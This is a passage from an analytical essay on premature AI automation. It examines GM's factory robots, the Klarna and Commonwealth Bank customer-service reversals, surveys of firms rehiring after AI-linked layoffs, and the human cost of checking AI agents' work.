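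Ford could divide its own results in the same way. If most of the improvement is in assembly faults, the cameras probably account for a good share of it. If most of it is in design faults, the engineers are the more likely explanation, since a camera can check whether a part is in the right place but not whether it is well designed. Comparing plants that installed the cameras at different times would help even more.

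### Testing timing against management

GM is again automating the Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero. It builds electric pickups and sport utility vehicles there, and has installed more than 50 new robots that attach parts alongside human workers, according to Assembly Magazine. Labour costs are again part of the background. GM estimated that its 2023 union contract would add about $500 to the cost of each vehicle, the Miami Herald reports.

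This is a much smaller step than the one GM took in 1985, and part of it involves inspection. Engineers at Factory Zero are testing an AI system that inspects every weld on every body. People could only check a sample, which was four parts a shift. Whether the system makes full inspection practical depends on how many bad welds it catches and how often it stops the line for good ones.

The older cases leave a gap where the most useful comparison would be.

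| | Few robots | Many robots |
|---|---|---|
| GM's traditional management | Fremont before 1982: poor | Hamtramck in 1985: poor |
| Toyota's methods, or similar ones | NUMMI from 1984: very good | Hamtramck in 2001: much improved |

The last case comes 16 years after the one above it, when both the robots and the management were better. To tell which made the difference, we would need a 1985 plant with Hamtramck's robots and NUMMI's management. If that plant had struggled too, the robots came too early; otherwise, GM's management was to blame.

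The closest thing to a controlled test is the data that MacDuffie and Pil describe, from 70 plants in 16 countries. The researchers recorded how many robots each plant had and how it organised its work, to estimate the effect of each. MacDuffie and Pil write that how production is organised matters more than heavy investment in high-tech equipment. But nobody assigned the plants their methods at random, and plants with good managers may also have had better suppliers or easier cars to build.

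A carmaker with several similar plants could test this properly today. It would install the same robots in every plant, but randomly choose some to spend a year beforehand making their work consistent and giving workers the power to stop the line. If only those plants did well, preparation would explain the difference. If every plant struggled, the robots would not be ready. A firm with several support offices could run the same test on AI agents for much less money.

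University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* attributes GM's troubles with automation to its management and its haste. Ford and Chrysler had come close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s and couldn't afford to automate as fast, so they did it more systematically and avoided those troubles. They were buying robots in the same decade as GM, so the technology of the time can't be the whole explanation.

Poor management probably explains GM's low productivity better than early timing does, because NUMMI did much better with the same workers and few robots. Timing better explains the breakdowns, since a robot that couldn't tell a Buick from a Cadillac wasn't ready for a line that built both, however good the managers were. But good managers would have discovered this by testing one robot before buying 260.

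## What did the customer-service reversals show?

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia are the two best-known firms to have changed course on AI in customer service, but both still use it for a large share of customer questions. Their main mistake was underestimating how much they would still need human staff.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, launched an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models at the start of 2024. A month later, it reported the results in an announcement that FF News reprinted as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The assistant had handled 2.3 million chats, two thirds of the total, which Klarna said equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it as highly as they rated human agents and finished their chats in under two minutes instead of eleven. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected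 the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

Most of the chats the assistant took were probably simple. The 700 figure works out at about 3,300 chats a month for each agent, or roughly three minutes of work per chat in a 160-hour month. The chats themselves may have lasted longer, because agents often handle several at once, but three minutes is very little work. The assistant's two thirds of the chats may therefore have been much less than two thirds of the work.

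In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, under a flexible scheme that he compared to Uber. But in the same month, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025), Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had held steady and that service costs had dropped from 32 cents a transaction to 19 in two years. Those two years began well before the assistant's launch, so it can't account for the whole drop. Quality could still have suffered if the satisfaction scores didn't measure what had got worse.

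The figure of 700 in accounts of this episode comes from Klarna's estimate of its assistant's work, but many accounts claim that Klarna dismissed 700 employees and then hired them back. Chum (2026) was still repeating the first half of that story in August 2026, in the title *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"). Klarna did lay off 700 people in 2022, before it had the assistant, but TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* notes that the two figures are unrelated.

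Klarna's whole workforce shrank from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*, it did this by not replacing people who left. Customer Experience Dive mentions some layoffs when the assistant arrived, so some people may have lost their jobs to it. Klarna added a new group of human agents in 2025 but did not give the assistant's work back to people.

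The assistant's workload grew. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million. Yet customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Costs could rise despite the savings because Klarna had 32% more active users and would have needed more human agents without the assistant. The $60 million therefore depends on a guess about what Klarna would otherwise have spent, which outsiders can't check.

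Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) show service costs rising again, though whether service is getting more expensive depends on what one divides by.

| Customer service and operations | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $51 million | $58 million | +14% |
| Per active customer | $0.46 | $0.48 | +5% |
| Per $1,000 of purchases | $1.64 | $1.58 | −3% |
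| Share of revenue | 6.2% | 5.6% | −10% |

The rise per customer doesn't prove that the AI is doing badly, because Klarna's customers now use more complicated products that probably lead to more questions, such as long instalment plans and a payment card with five times as many users as a year before. The results don't include the AI's share of chats or its satisfaction scores, so they can't show whether quality has recovered since Siemiatkowski's admission.

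### Measures that improve when customers give up

Most firms judge customer-service AI by how many contacts it keeps from reaching a human agent (deflection), how long human agents spend on each contact (handling time), and the average cost per contact. All three depend on which customers reach a human agent, as well as on how well customers are helped.

In the shop's earlier figures, every ticket took $6 worth of a person's time. In this example, easy tickets take three minutes, hard ones take 13, and each minute costs $1. Seventy percent of tickets are easy, so the average is still $6. The shop then gives an AI agent 600 easy tickets out of every 1,000, at $0.50 each, and for simplicity the agent gets them all right. In the last column, the shop also hides its phone number, and 100 customers with hard problems try the agent without success and give up.

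| For every 1,000 tickets | People only | Agent takes 600 easy tickets | 100 hard cases also give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets that reach a person | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Human work | 6,000 minutes | 4,200 minutes | 2,900 minutes |
| Average time for a human ticket | 6 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Total cost to the shop | $6,000 | $4,500 | $3,250 |
| Customers helped | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

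In the middle column, the agent does its job perfectly, and the remaining human tickets take 75% longer on average. This is because the agent now handles the easy tickets that used to bring down the average, not because anyone is working more slowly. A manager who watches handling time might blame the staff. A manager who watches deflection might make a worse mistake and cut 60% of the staff because 60% fewer tickets reach a person. But the work has only fallen by 30%, so the remaining staff would have 2,400 minutes to do 4,200 minutes of work.

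That mistake is enough to cause a reversal even when the AI works as the vendor promised. Queues grow, the firm pays for overtime and hires people again, and a newspaper reports that the AI has failed.

In the last column, all three measures improve because the shop has stopped helping 100 customers. The cost per customer helped also falls, from $4.50 to $3.61, so it doesn't reveal this either. The customers who gave up had the most expensive problems. If each loses $100, they lose $10,000 in total, while the shop saves $1,250. A customer can sometimes recover such a loss from the firm, as a passenger did after Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong advice, but most people won't bother over $100.

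Satisfaction scores can also mislead when the AI gets easier tickets than people do. Suppose the AI handles only easy tickets and customers rate it 4.4 out of 5, while they rate people 4.6 on easy tickets and 4.0 on hard ones. If people handle 100 easy tickets and 300 hard ones, their average is 4.15, so the AI scores higher overall despite doing worse on easy tickets. Klarna's report that its assistant scores as highly as its human agents therefore means little unless both had the same kinds of chat.

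The drop in repeat inquiries is a better sign, because customers whose problems remain will often come back. But it isn't conclusive, since customers who give up don't come back either, and simple problems are less likely to need a second contact.

Klarna probably didn't automate simple chats too early, since it has kept the assistant on them even while openly looking for ways to improve quality. Siemiatkowski's account is consistent with Klarna trying to save too much on harder cases. Customers got worse service, and Klarna would have lost business if they left. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had focused on costs without considering that it might lose customers. If she is right, Klarna made a mistake by its own standards. But if few customers left, Klarna saved money at customers' expense and changed course for another reason,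 perhaps its reputation. Klarna's published figures aren't enough to tell which happened.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, put an AI "voice bot" on its customer phone line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they need and passes them to the right specialist (iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*), and the bank said it also handled simple queries. In July, with at most two months of results, the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of which it linked to the bot (American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*).

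Commonwealth Bank said that its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Union members disagreed, describing rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts.

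The bank admitted an error but didn't specify what it had overlooked. It told Information Age (*CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error*) that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank or leaving with a payment. The bank's statement doesn't mention call volumes, so the claim that they rose relies on the union's account.

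Even if accurate, the bank's claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week would have been a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. Its contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*), or at least 250,000 a week. The claimed reduction was therefore less than 1%, which a storm or a problem with the bank's app could easily hide. The bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff, or one for every hundred or so weekly calls, so 2,000 calls are the work of about 20 people.

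This calculation is rough, because the figures come from different dates and the bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on. But the calls a bot removes are usually the short ones, so the true number could be well below 20. The bank would have needed much better evidence that the bot was saving time elsewhere.

The job cuts were clearly premature, in the sense that the bank misjudged its own costs, but the bot itself may not have been. If all it did was reduce calls by less than 1%, it would be a good example of so-so automation, because 45 people would have lost their jobs for a barely noticeable gain.

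The bank also came close to losing people who knew how to improve its AI. Kathryn Sullivan had worked there for 25 years and spent the last few of them writing and testing answers for its chatbot, Bumblebee. When that work was finished, the bank made her redundant. "We made a mistake," its chairman, Paul O'Malley, told the annual meeting, according to AAP's *Bank admits mistake over worker who lost job to AI*. Her case closely fits a pattern that Catalini and colleagues describe, in which experts who correct an AI help to automate their own work.

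The bank did not give up on automation. By July 2026 it had a new system, built with Microsoft, for more than two million conversations a month. The system sends simple questions to a bot, takes fraud disputes through fixed steps and passes vulnerable customers to a person with a summary of the conversation. Tarre reports that in May, 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations reached a resolution without leaving the messaging channel. That figure is high, but like any deflection measure it can include customers who just stopped typing, unless the bank separates them from those who got an answer. A survey that counted reversals would still include the bank, even though it continued to automate.

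### Ordering at the drive-through

In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would end its test of AI voice ordering at drive-throughs, which by then covered more than 100 restaurants, but said it still expected to use voice ordering in the future. Drive-through ordering looks like an easier job for AI than a bank's phone line, because the menu is short, the conversation lasts about a minute, and the customer can read the order on a screen before paying. McDonald's began the test in 2021 and later developed the system with IBM. Chris Kempczinski, its chief executive, said in 2021 that the system got about 85% of orders right at ten Chicago restaurants and that staff had to step in on about a fifth of orders.

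An invented example shows why 85% accuracy might not be enough. If a worker costs $18 an hour and takes an order in a minute, each order costs 30 cents. An AI that takes four in five orders without help saves 24 cents an order, before its own fees. If a wrong order costs $4 in food and time, that saving disappears once the AI gets six more orders per hundred wrong than a person would. Staff mishear orders too, so an AI with 85% accuracy might be only five or ten points worse than they are. It would save a little money before fees at five points and lose money at ten.

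The 24 cents may not be a real saving either. The person taking orders often also handles payments or packs bags, so the restaurant can't cut its staff by a fifth of a worker. It gains only if that person gets more of the other work done.

Taco Bell had put AI voice ordering into more than 500 restaurants by August 2025. That month, Dane Mathews, its chief digital and technology officer, told *The Wall Street Journal* that results were mixed and that people might do better in busy restaurants with long queues. Customers had posted videos of the system's mistakes, and one had ordered 18,000 cups of water. Taco Bell reported that the AI had taken two million orders, but that figure does not measure accuracy. The water order was easy to deal with because no one would try to fill it. A more typical error is a missing taco that the customer discovers at home, and the customer usually bears the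 loss.

Another supplier, Presto Automation, sold voice ordering to several American chains and disclosed in 2023 that off-site workers were helping with more than 70% of orders. Customers at the window couldn't have known this, and a restaurant that judged the system by how few of its own staff handled an order would have missed most of the human work.

McDonald's tried the system in about a hundred of its more than 13,000 US restaurants and stopped when the results were disappointing. The test may have lost money, and McDonald's didn't find it worth expanding, but that doesn't make it a mistake. The shop ran a similar limited test when it gave its agent a tenth of the hard tickets.

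### What field studies found

The best-known study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers an earlier period and a different use of AI. It followed 5,172 support agents at a software company that introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. The company gave it to different groups at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it.

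Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents improved much more, in both speed and quality. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on the chats of the company's best agents, so its suggestions helped beginners a lot but added little to what the best agents already knew.

We can learn little from this result about what happens when nobody reads a reply before it goes out, although people often cite it in favour of automating support. A human agent who knew the customer's problem read every suggestion and could discard it. In the terms of the ticket formula, the firm reviewed everything, at almost no extra cost because the agent was already in the conversation. If the firm had removed the agents, it would have had to pay for review separately or go without.

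Newer experiments test AI that talks to people by itself. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment company that interviews applicants for customer-service jobs. About 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to be interviewed by a person, by an AI voice agent or by whichever of the two they preferred. Human recruiters assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire. When the AI did the interviews, 12% more applicants received a job offer and 17% more were still in the job after a month than when a person did them. Of the applicants who were given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

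This is strong evidence that an AI can replace a person in a long conversation without making the result worse, partly because the company measured something that mattered a month later. But an interview follows a script, and the AI couldn't promise anyone a refund, as a customer-service agent might. The company also automated only the conversation. People still did the review and made the decision that would have been expensive to get wrong.

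The Taobao experiment is closer to the shop's situation, since the AI there dealt with real complaints. Chats ran longer after a handover to a person, so to estimate its saving, a firm has to subtract the cost of that extra time from the usual cost of the chats the AI finished. Suppose an ordinary chat costs $6 of a worker's time, the AI finishes 35 chats in a hundred, and each of the other 65 takes a fifth longer. The firm saves $210 on the first group and loses $78 on the second, which cuts the apparent saving by more than a third, before counting the cost of the AI or any errors.

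Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, found that generative AI could also increase sales. An online retailer tried it in seven parts of its business, each time giving it to randomly chosen customers or products. The effect on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%, and the largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. The size of the gain depended on what the retailer had been doing before. An AI that replaces a good human agent has to meet a much higher standard than one that answers questions nobody had time for, which can be worth having even if a person would answer them better.

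These studies suggest that AI performs well in support when the questions are simple, a person can take over early, and nobody was doing the job well before. They don't show whether the firms in the news were right to automate. The models in all of them are now old. A current model would leave staff with fewer but harder chats, each of which might take even more time.

### What a firm would have to publish

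Klarna could settle most of the argument about its assistant by sending a random 1% of incoming chats straight to a person and the rest to the assistant as usual. On its 2024 figures, that would be about 23,000 chats a month, or the work of about seven agents. Random assignment would give both groups the same mix of easy and hard problems, which would remove the distortion in the ordinary scores.

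The firm would then have to find out whether customers' problems were solved, including those of customers who left without an answer. It could ask a sample of customers two weeks later, and have experienced staff check the same chats for mistakes the customers hadn't noticed. Combining these results with the cost of the AI and of the time human agents spent on handovers would give the full cost per solved problem for each group.

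If the AI group cost the firm more, the automation was premature in the ordinary sense. If it saved the firm a few percent, it was so-so automation. If the firm saved a lot but customers in the AI group lost more than it saved, the firm profited from errors at its customers' expense. To reveal this last case, the firm would have to publish an estimate of what the average unsolved problem cost the customer, and firms have little reason to do so.

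A bank that wants to cut jobs could start by measuring how much time its staff spend on calls. Commonwealth Bank would have needed weekly totals for several months before and after the bot arrived, including overtime and team leaders' time. It would have had a case for the cuts if those totals had fallen by the work of 45 people, but according to the union, managers were offering overtime.

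## How often do firms reverse AI job cuts?

Nobody has a reliable figure. Three surveys from 2026 suggest that reversals are common, but the surveys' sponsors sell hiring or layoff services, and the most quoted result is far too high to be true. The best figure from employers' own records is a rehiring rate of 5.3%, which covers people laid off for any reason.

The Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford cases don't show how often firms reverse AI job cuts, because reporters pick cases that make a good story. Many other reversals may go unreported because, as Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*, firms don't always announce them. Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at the testing company SHL, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have loved the original cuts, which gives a firm a reason to rehire quietly.

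### Three surveys and their sponsors

Careerminds, which sells services that help laid-off workers find new jobs, published its survey of human-resources (HR) staff as *AI-led layoffs* (2026). The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed hiring managers for *Navigating the AI era*. SHL paid for an online survey of employed people, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the survey's method.

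| | Careerminds | Robert Half | SHL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 600 HR staff who had made layoffs in the past year | More than 2,000 American hiring managers | 1,029 American and 1,007 British adults with jobs |
| When | February 2026 | July 2026 | June and July 2026 |
| Main result | 35.6% of firms had refilled more than half of the roles they cut | 32% of those who cut positions after adopting AI had since added them back | 19% of the Americans and 13% of the British said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |
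| What the sponsor sells | Outplacement and workforce planning | Staffing | Tests for assessing employees |

All three sponsors gain if employers decide they cut jobs too hastily. The answers may still be true, but the sponsors have a reason to choose the most dramatic wording, and some did.

### A third of which firms?

Robert Half's 32% is a share of the managers whose firms had cut positions. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* gives the figure as "3 in 10 employers", which makes it a share of all employers, including those that never cut a job.

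The difference can be large. Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had cut staff because of AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). If the same were true of 1,000 employers in general, 200 would have cut jobs and 64 would have restored some, or 6% of the total instead of 30%. (The 20% is not a safe guess for other groups. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports another Gartner survey in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforce.)

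The 32% is also a share of firms, not jobs, so it doesn't measure how many jobs came back. If 100 firms each cut ten jobs and 32 of them later restored some, the share of jobs restored could range from about 3%, if each of the 32 restored one job, to 32%, if each restored all ten.

Careerminds more usefully asked what share of its cut roles each firm had refilled. Besides the 35.6% of firms that had refilled more than half, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. If every firm cut the same number of roles, between 26% and 60% of the roles came back, which would be a large share, especially within a year or so.

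The rest of the Careerminds page gives some reason for caution, though. According to one heading, 75% of organisations found that AI redundancies "cost more than they saved", but the share given in the text below is 30.9%, with 42.37% breaking even and 26.69% coming out ahead. These can't be shares of all 600 respondents, unless Careerminds weighted the answers, because 254 people out of 600 would be 42.33% and 255 would be 42.5%. The figures fit a group of 472, which may be the "over three in four" whose firms had laid people off because of technology such as AI.

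Repeated coverage of the same survey makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In July, CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) presented as new what appears to be the February survey. The "9 in 10" in its title includes the 50.3% who would make only selective changes, such as cutting different roles.

A firm that refills more than half of the roles it cut hasn't necessarily lost money. Suppose a firm cuts ten jobs that pay $60,000 each, pays $15,000 in severance for each, and rents an AI system for $100,000 a year. Six months later it refills some of the jobs at $72,000, and each new hire costs $20,000 to recruit and train. After two years, the firm is $82,000 ahead if it refilled six jobs and $174,000 behind if it refilled eight.

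The most relevant result on whether firms underestimate oversight is that 54.6% told Careerminds the AI had needed more human oversight than they expected. Careerminds lists this among the reasons that layoffs disappointed, so the percentage may leave out firms that were satisfied. Robert Half's figures suggest a smaller problem. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports that 38% of the American managers whose firms restored roles said the work needed more oversight and quality control than expected. Because 32% of the firms that made cuts restored roles, that is about 12% of the firms that made cuts. The 12% leaves out firms whose remaining staff provided the extra oversight, so the true share is probably between 12% and 54.6%.

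### Thirty million people

SHL's result is easier to check, because it implies a number of people. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% of them is roughly 30 million. (Hong's headline turns this into nearly 20% of workers *replaced by AI*, which would be a far smaller number. The article itself gives the right base, which is everyone who answered.)

American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, for all reasons, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). At that rate, they would have let about 69 million people go between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the time of the survey. SHL's figure could be right only if AI caused more than four in ten of those job losses and employers asked every worker who lost a job to AI to come back.

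Other counts are even further from SHL's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years, whatever the cause. That leaves out people with newer jobs, so it can't refute SHL by itself. Employers gave AI as a reason for 54,836 announced job cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, according to figures Hong cites from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Many cuts are never announced, but even ten times the combined total would be under two million.

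SHL's survey may be so far off partly because of the phrase "replaced by AI". McCann (2026) reports in *Study Finds 1 in 5 Workers Say AI Has Replaced Part of Their Job* that one in five full-time workers surveyed by Epoch AI and Ipsos said AI had replaced *parts* of their job. A worker whose boss gave her monthly report to a chatbot and later handed it back to her could fairly say that AI had replaced her and that she had been asked back. SmarterArticles describes the group as people who had been "laid off or replaced by AI". If SHL's question used that wording, people laid off for reasons unrelated to AI might also say yes, such as a builder laid off for the winter and recalled in spring.

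People also don't always know why they lost a job, because they rely on what their manager told them, and the manager may have preferred to blame software.

Online surveys can also overcount rare experiences. People on online panels usually earn a small reward for finishing, and some click through without reading. This hardly matters when half the population would answer yes, but when few would, mistaken yeses can outnumber real ones. Suppose that five of SHL's 1,029 Americans really had been replaced and asked back, and that one in ten of the others ticked yes by mistake. The survey would then count 107 people, or 10%, and 102 of those answers would be mistakes. The 5% margin of error that CNBC reported covers only chance differences in who was picked, not mistaken answers.

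SHL's figure is therefore useless as a rate, although it does suggest that many people have some experience they would describe in these words.

The rate is much lower in employers' records. The workforce software company Visier examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). This figure counts actual rehires, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or choice of words. But Visier counted people who came back, whereas Careerminds counted roles, which a firm can refill with somebody else. Visier's analysis also covers all layoffs and came out in November 2025, before most of the cuts that employers have attributed to AI, so it doesn't measure whether firms reverse those cuts more often than others.

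### Cuts that AI didn't cause

Suppose an insurer loses a large client and lays off 50 clerks. Its chief executive tells investors that AI has made the clerks unnecessary, because that sounds better than losing a client. A year later, the insurer wins a new client and hires 50 clerks. Its HR manager could truthfully report in a survey that the firm had restored roles it cut during its adoption of AI, even though AI never did any of the clerks' work.

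Andrea Derler, a principal at Visier, told Axios that AI can be a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". Forrester, quoted in Briefly's *AI layoffs to backfire*, says executives often lay people off because of what they expect AI to do. Bussewitz adds that some firms cut jobs to free up money for developing AI. AI is a real cause of those cuts, but it hasn't taken over the work.

The reasons managers give for restoring roles fit this explanation. In Robert Half's Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers, 34% of those who had cut jobs during early AI adoption had restored the same or very similar ones. The most common reasons, at 38% each, were a need for more oversight than expected and a rise in business demand, and 37% said their teams hadn't fully or consistently adopted the AI tools. The eight reasons listed in Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired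 after AI layoffs?* add up to 289%, so the average manager gave about three, and the survey can't show how many roles would have come back if demand had stayed flat.

A firm that cuts jobs before its AI can do the work leaves that work undone or gives it to the remaining staff. That is a mistake, but it isn't premature automation in the sense used here, because the firm hasn't automated anything.

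Employers gave AI as a reason for 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025, which totaled 1.21 million according to GlobeSt's *Labor market holds steady amid mounting job cuts* (2026). In 2026 the monthly average of cuts attributed to AI rose to about 12,000, still less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges in a typical month. Neither share measures how many cuts AI caused, because some firms blame AI for cuts that had other causes, and others may use AI to cut jobs without mentioning it.

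The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects monthly layoff figures from employers, but these don't identify AI as a cause, so one can only look for patterns. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that in October 2026 job openings rose in finance and professional services, two fields especially exposed to AI, while the overall layoff rate held steady. This is evidence against a large wave of AI layoffs so far. It is of little use for judging firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna mostly did, because layoff figures don't count those departures.

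A survey by the financial data company S&P Global covers both kinds of reduction. Over the past year, the share of firms that said they employed fewer people because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share that said they employed more. This doesn't mean that AI removed 5% of jobs, and the result depends on managers judging the cause correctly. Still, S&P Global's previous report found a neutral to slightly positive effect, so AI's effect on employment may have changed.

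### Who comes back, and on what terms

Forecasts disagree about whether workers gain or lose from a reversal. SmarterArticles reports Gartner's prediction that by 2029 firms will need to rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI, at a higher cost. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* reports that Forrester expects firms to reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, but with the jobs returning abroad or at much lower pay. Both forecasts could be right about different workers, since a firm has to pay what an expert asks if it needs her in particular, but can look for someone cheaper if it only needs the work done.

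SHL asked what returning workers would want. About half wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40% wanted to know how the firm would use AI in their role. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology. But these answers come from the same group that is far too large to be real, and they don't show what terms returning workers got. None of the surveys compares people's pay before they were laid off with their pay after they returned. Dataconomy's *Employers regret AI layoffs and rush to rehire former talent* (2025) mentions people returning as advisers or contractors but gives no numbers.

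The terms affect what the firm gets back. The invoice clerk from the earlier example earned $50,000 and knew which manager to call about an odd order. If her old employer persuades her to return for $60,000, it recovers that knowledge. If it hires somebody abroad for $20,000 instead, it gets its invoices processed but lacks her knowledge, at least for a while. A survey would count one restored role in either case. Yet 40% of the American managers in Robert Half's survey said they restored roles because the work required knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and a new employee wouldn't have much of that either.

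Firms sometimes rehire for a different role from the one they cut. Deborah Bottineau of Robert Half told Human Resources Director that firms should rethink these jobs before advertising them again, and look for people who can check AI's output. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggested to Bussewitz that a returning retail worker could audit a chatbot's conversations with customers. If a firm cuts ten support workers and later hires three auditors because it found that the AI needs oversight, it has restored three jobs but hasn't reversed its automation, since the AI still does all the original work.

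### Following the same work

A reliable estimate of how often firms reverse AI job cuts would require records that begin before the cuts. A group of firms would list the tasks in each role and the hours people spent on them, then record which roles they cut and which tasks an AI system was already doing at the time. Two years later, researchers would check who does those tasks. They would need to track tasks rather than job titles, because Gartner expects many firms to bring customer-service jobs back under new names. They would also need invoices from contractors and suppliers abroad, because their work doesn't appear on the firm's payroll.

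Researchers should also ask the same firms about roles they cut for other reasons, because firms refill some of those too. If firms refilled 30% of the roles they cut because of AI and 20% of comparable roles they cut for other reasons, only the extra 10 percentage points, not the full 30%, would suggest a problem with AI.

Researchers could then sort the refilled roles by why firms refilled them. Roles refilled because the AI made too many errors, or because its work took too long to check, would count as premature automation if the firm's full costs confirmed it, but roles refilled because sales rose would not. Visier already has the employment records for 142 companies, so researchers would only need to add a record of what the AI was doing on the day each person left.

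## How much does it cost to supervise AI agents?

Supervising an AI agent can take anywhere from a few seconds to longer than doing the work by hand, and few firms know how long it takes them. The best measurements come from programming, because software teams already record who wrote and who approved each change, but even studies of programming usually time only part of the work.

The ticket formula counted the time people spend reviewing outputs and fixing bad ones. People also spend time telling the agent what to do, watching it work and dealing with the damage when a mistake gets through.

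### Five kinds of work

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology lab. Scientists there test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary lab tasks, then try to work out whether the agents did them properly.

Supervision costs start with the instructions, and the lab's scientists argued about how detailed these should be. A short prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the output it should produce, while a long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper code. Rachel, who ran the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution", making the test unfair because the scientists would have done the hard part themselves. For a firm, the similar problem is financial, because the time an expert spends writing instructions reduces the savings from using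 the agent. This set-up cost matters most for a task the firm will run only once.

Watching an agent live lets a person stop it before a small mistake grows, but agents are hard to follow because they work fast and change their plans as they go. A quick way to check their work helps. For example, one of the lab's tasks was to label the moments when a fly's leg is on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher named Ryo plots both and checks that the two lines move in opposite directions. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The lab makes such checks after a run, but a person could use the same plot during one.

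Ryo also described a mistake that this plot would not show. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is off by one video frame.

Checking how an agent got its answer usually takes much more work than checking the answer itself. In another of the lab's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer passed the lab's numerical test. The team discovered the problem only by going through the agent's steps.

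Reviewing an agent's steps can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour, and a person could probably have answered the question herself in that time.

Someone then has to correct the agent's work. If the agent has done 80% of a task, that person has to find out whether the rest is routine cleanup or a sign that the first 80% is wrong too. Checking this takes time even when there is little to fix.

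Incidents are another cost. In *The Autonomy Tax*, lambpetros retells the case of a purchasing agent that got inconsistent responses from a supplier's website and kept retrying. In three minutes it submitted 12 purchase requests for $399 each. The company's software checked each request separately and approved them all, for a total of $4,788, and nobody noticed for five days. (The story comes from a company that sells virtual payment cards, which didn't name the customer.) Careful review of individual purchases might not have helped, because each one looked reasonable. A simple limit on repeated purchases would have helped, and it would have cost very little to run.

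### What studies of programmers found

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful measurement of the total, a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

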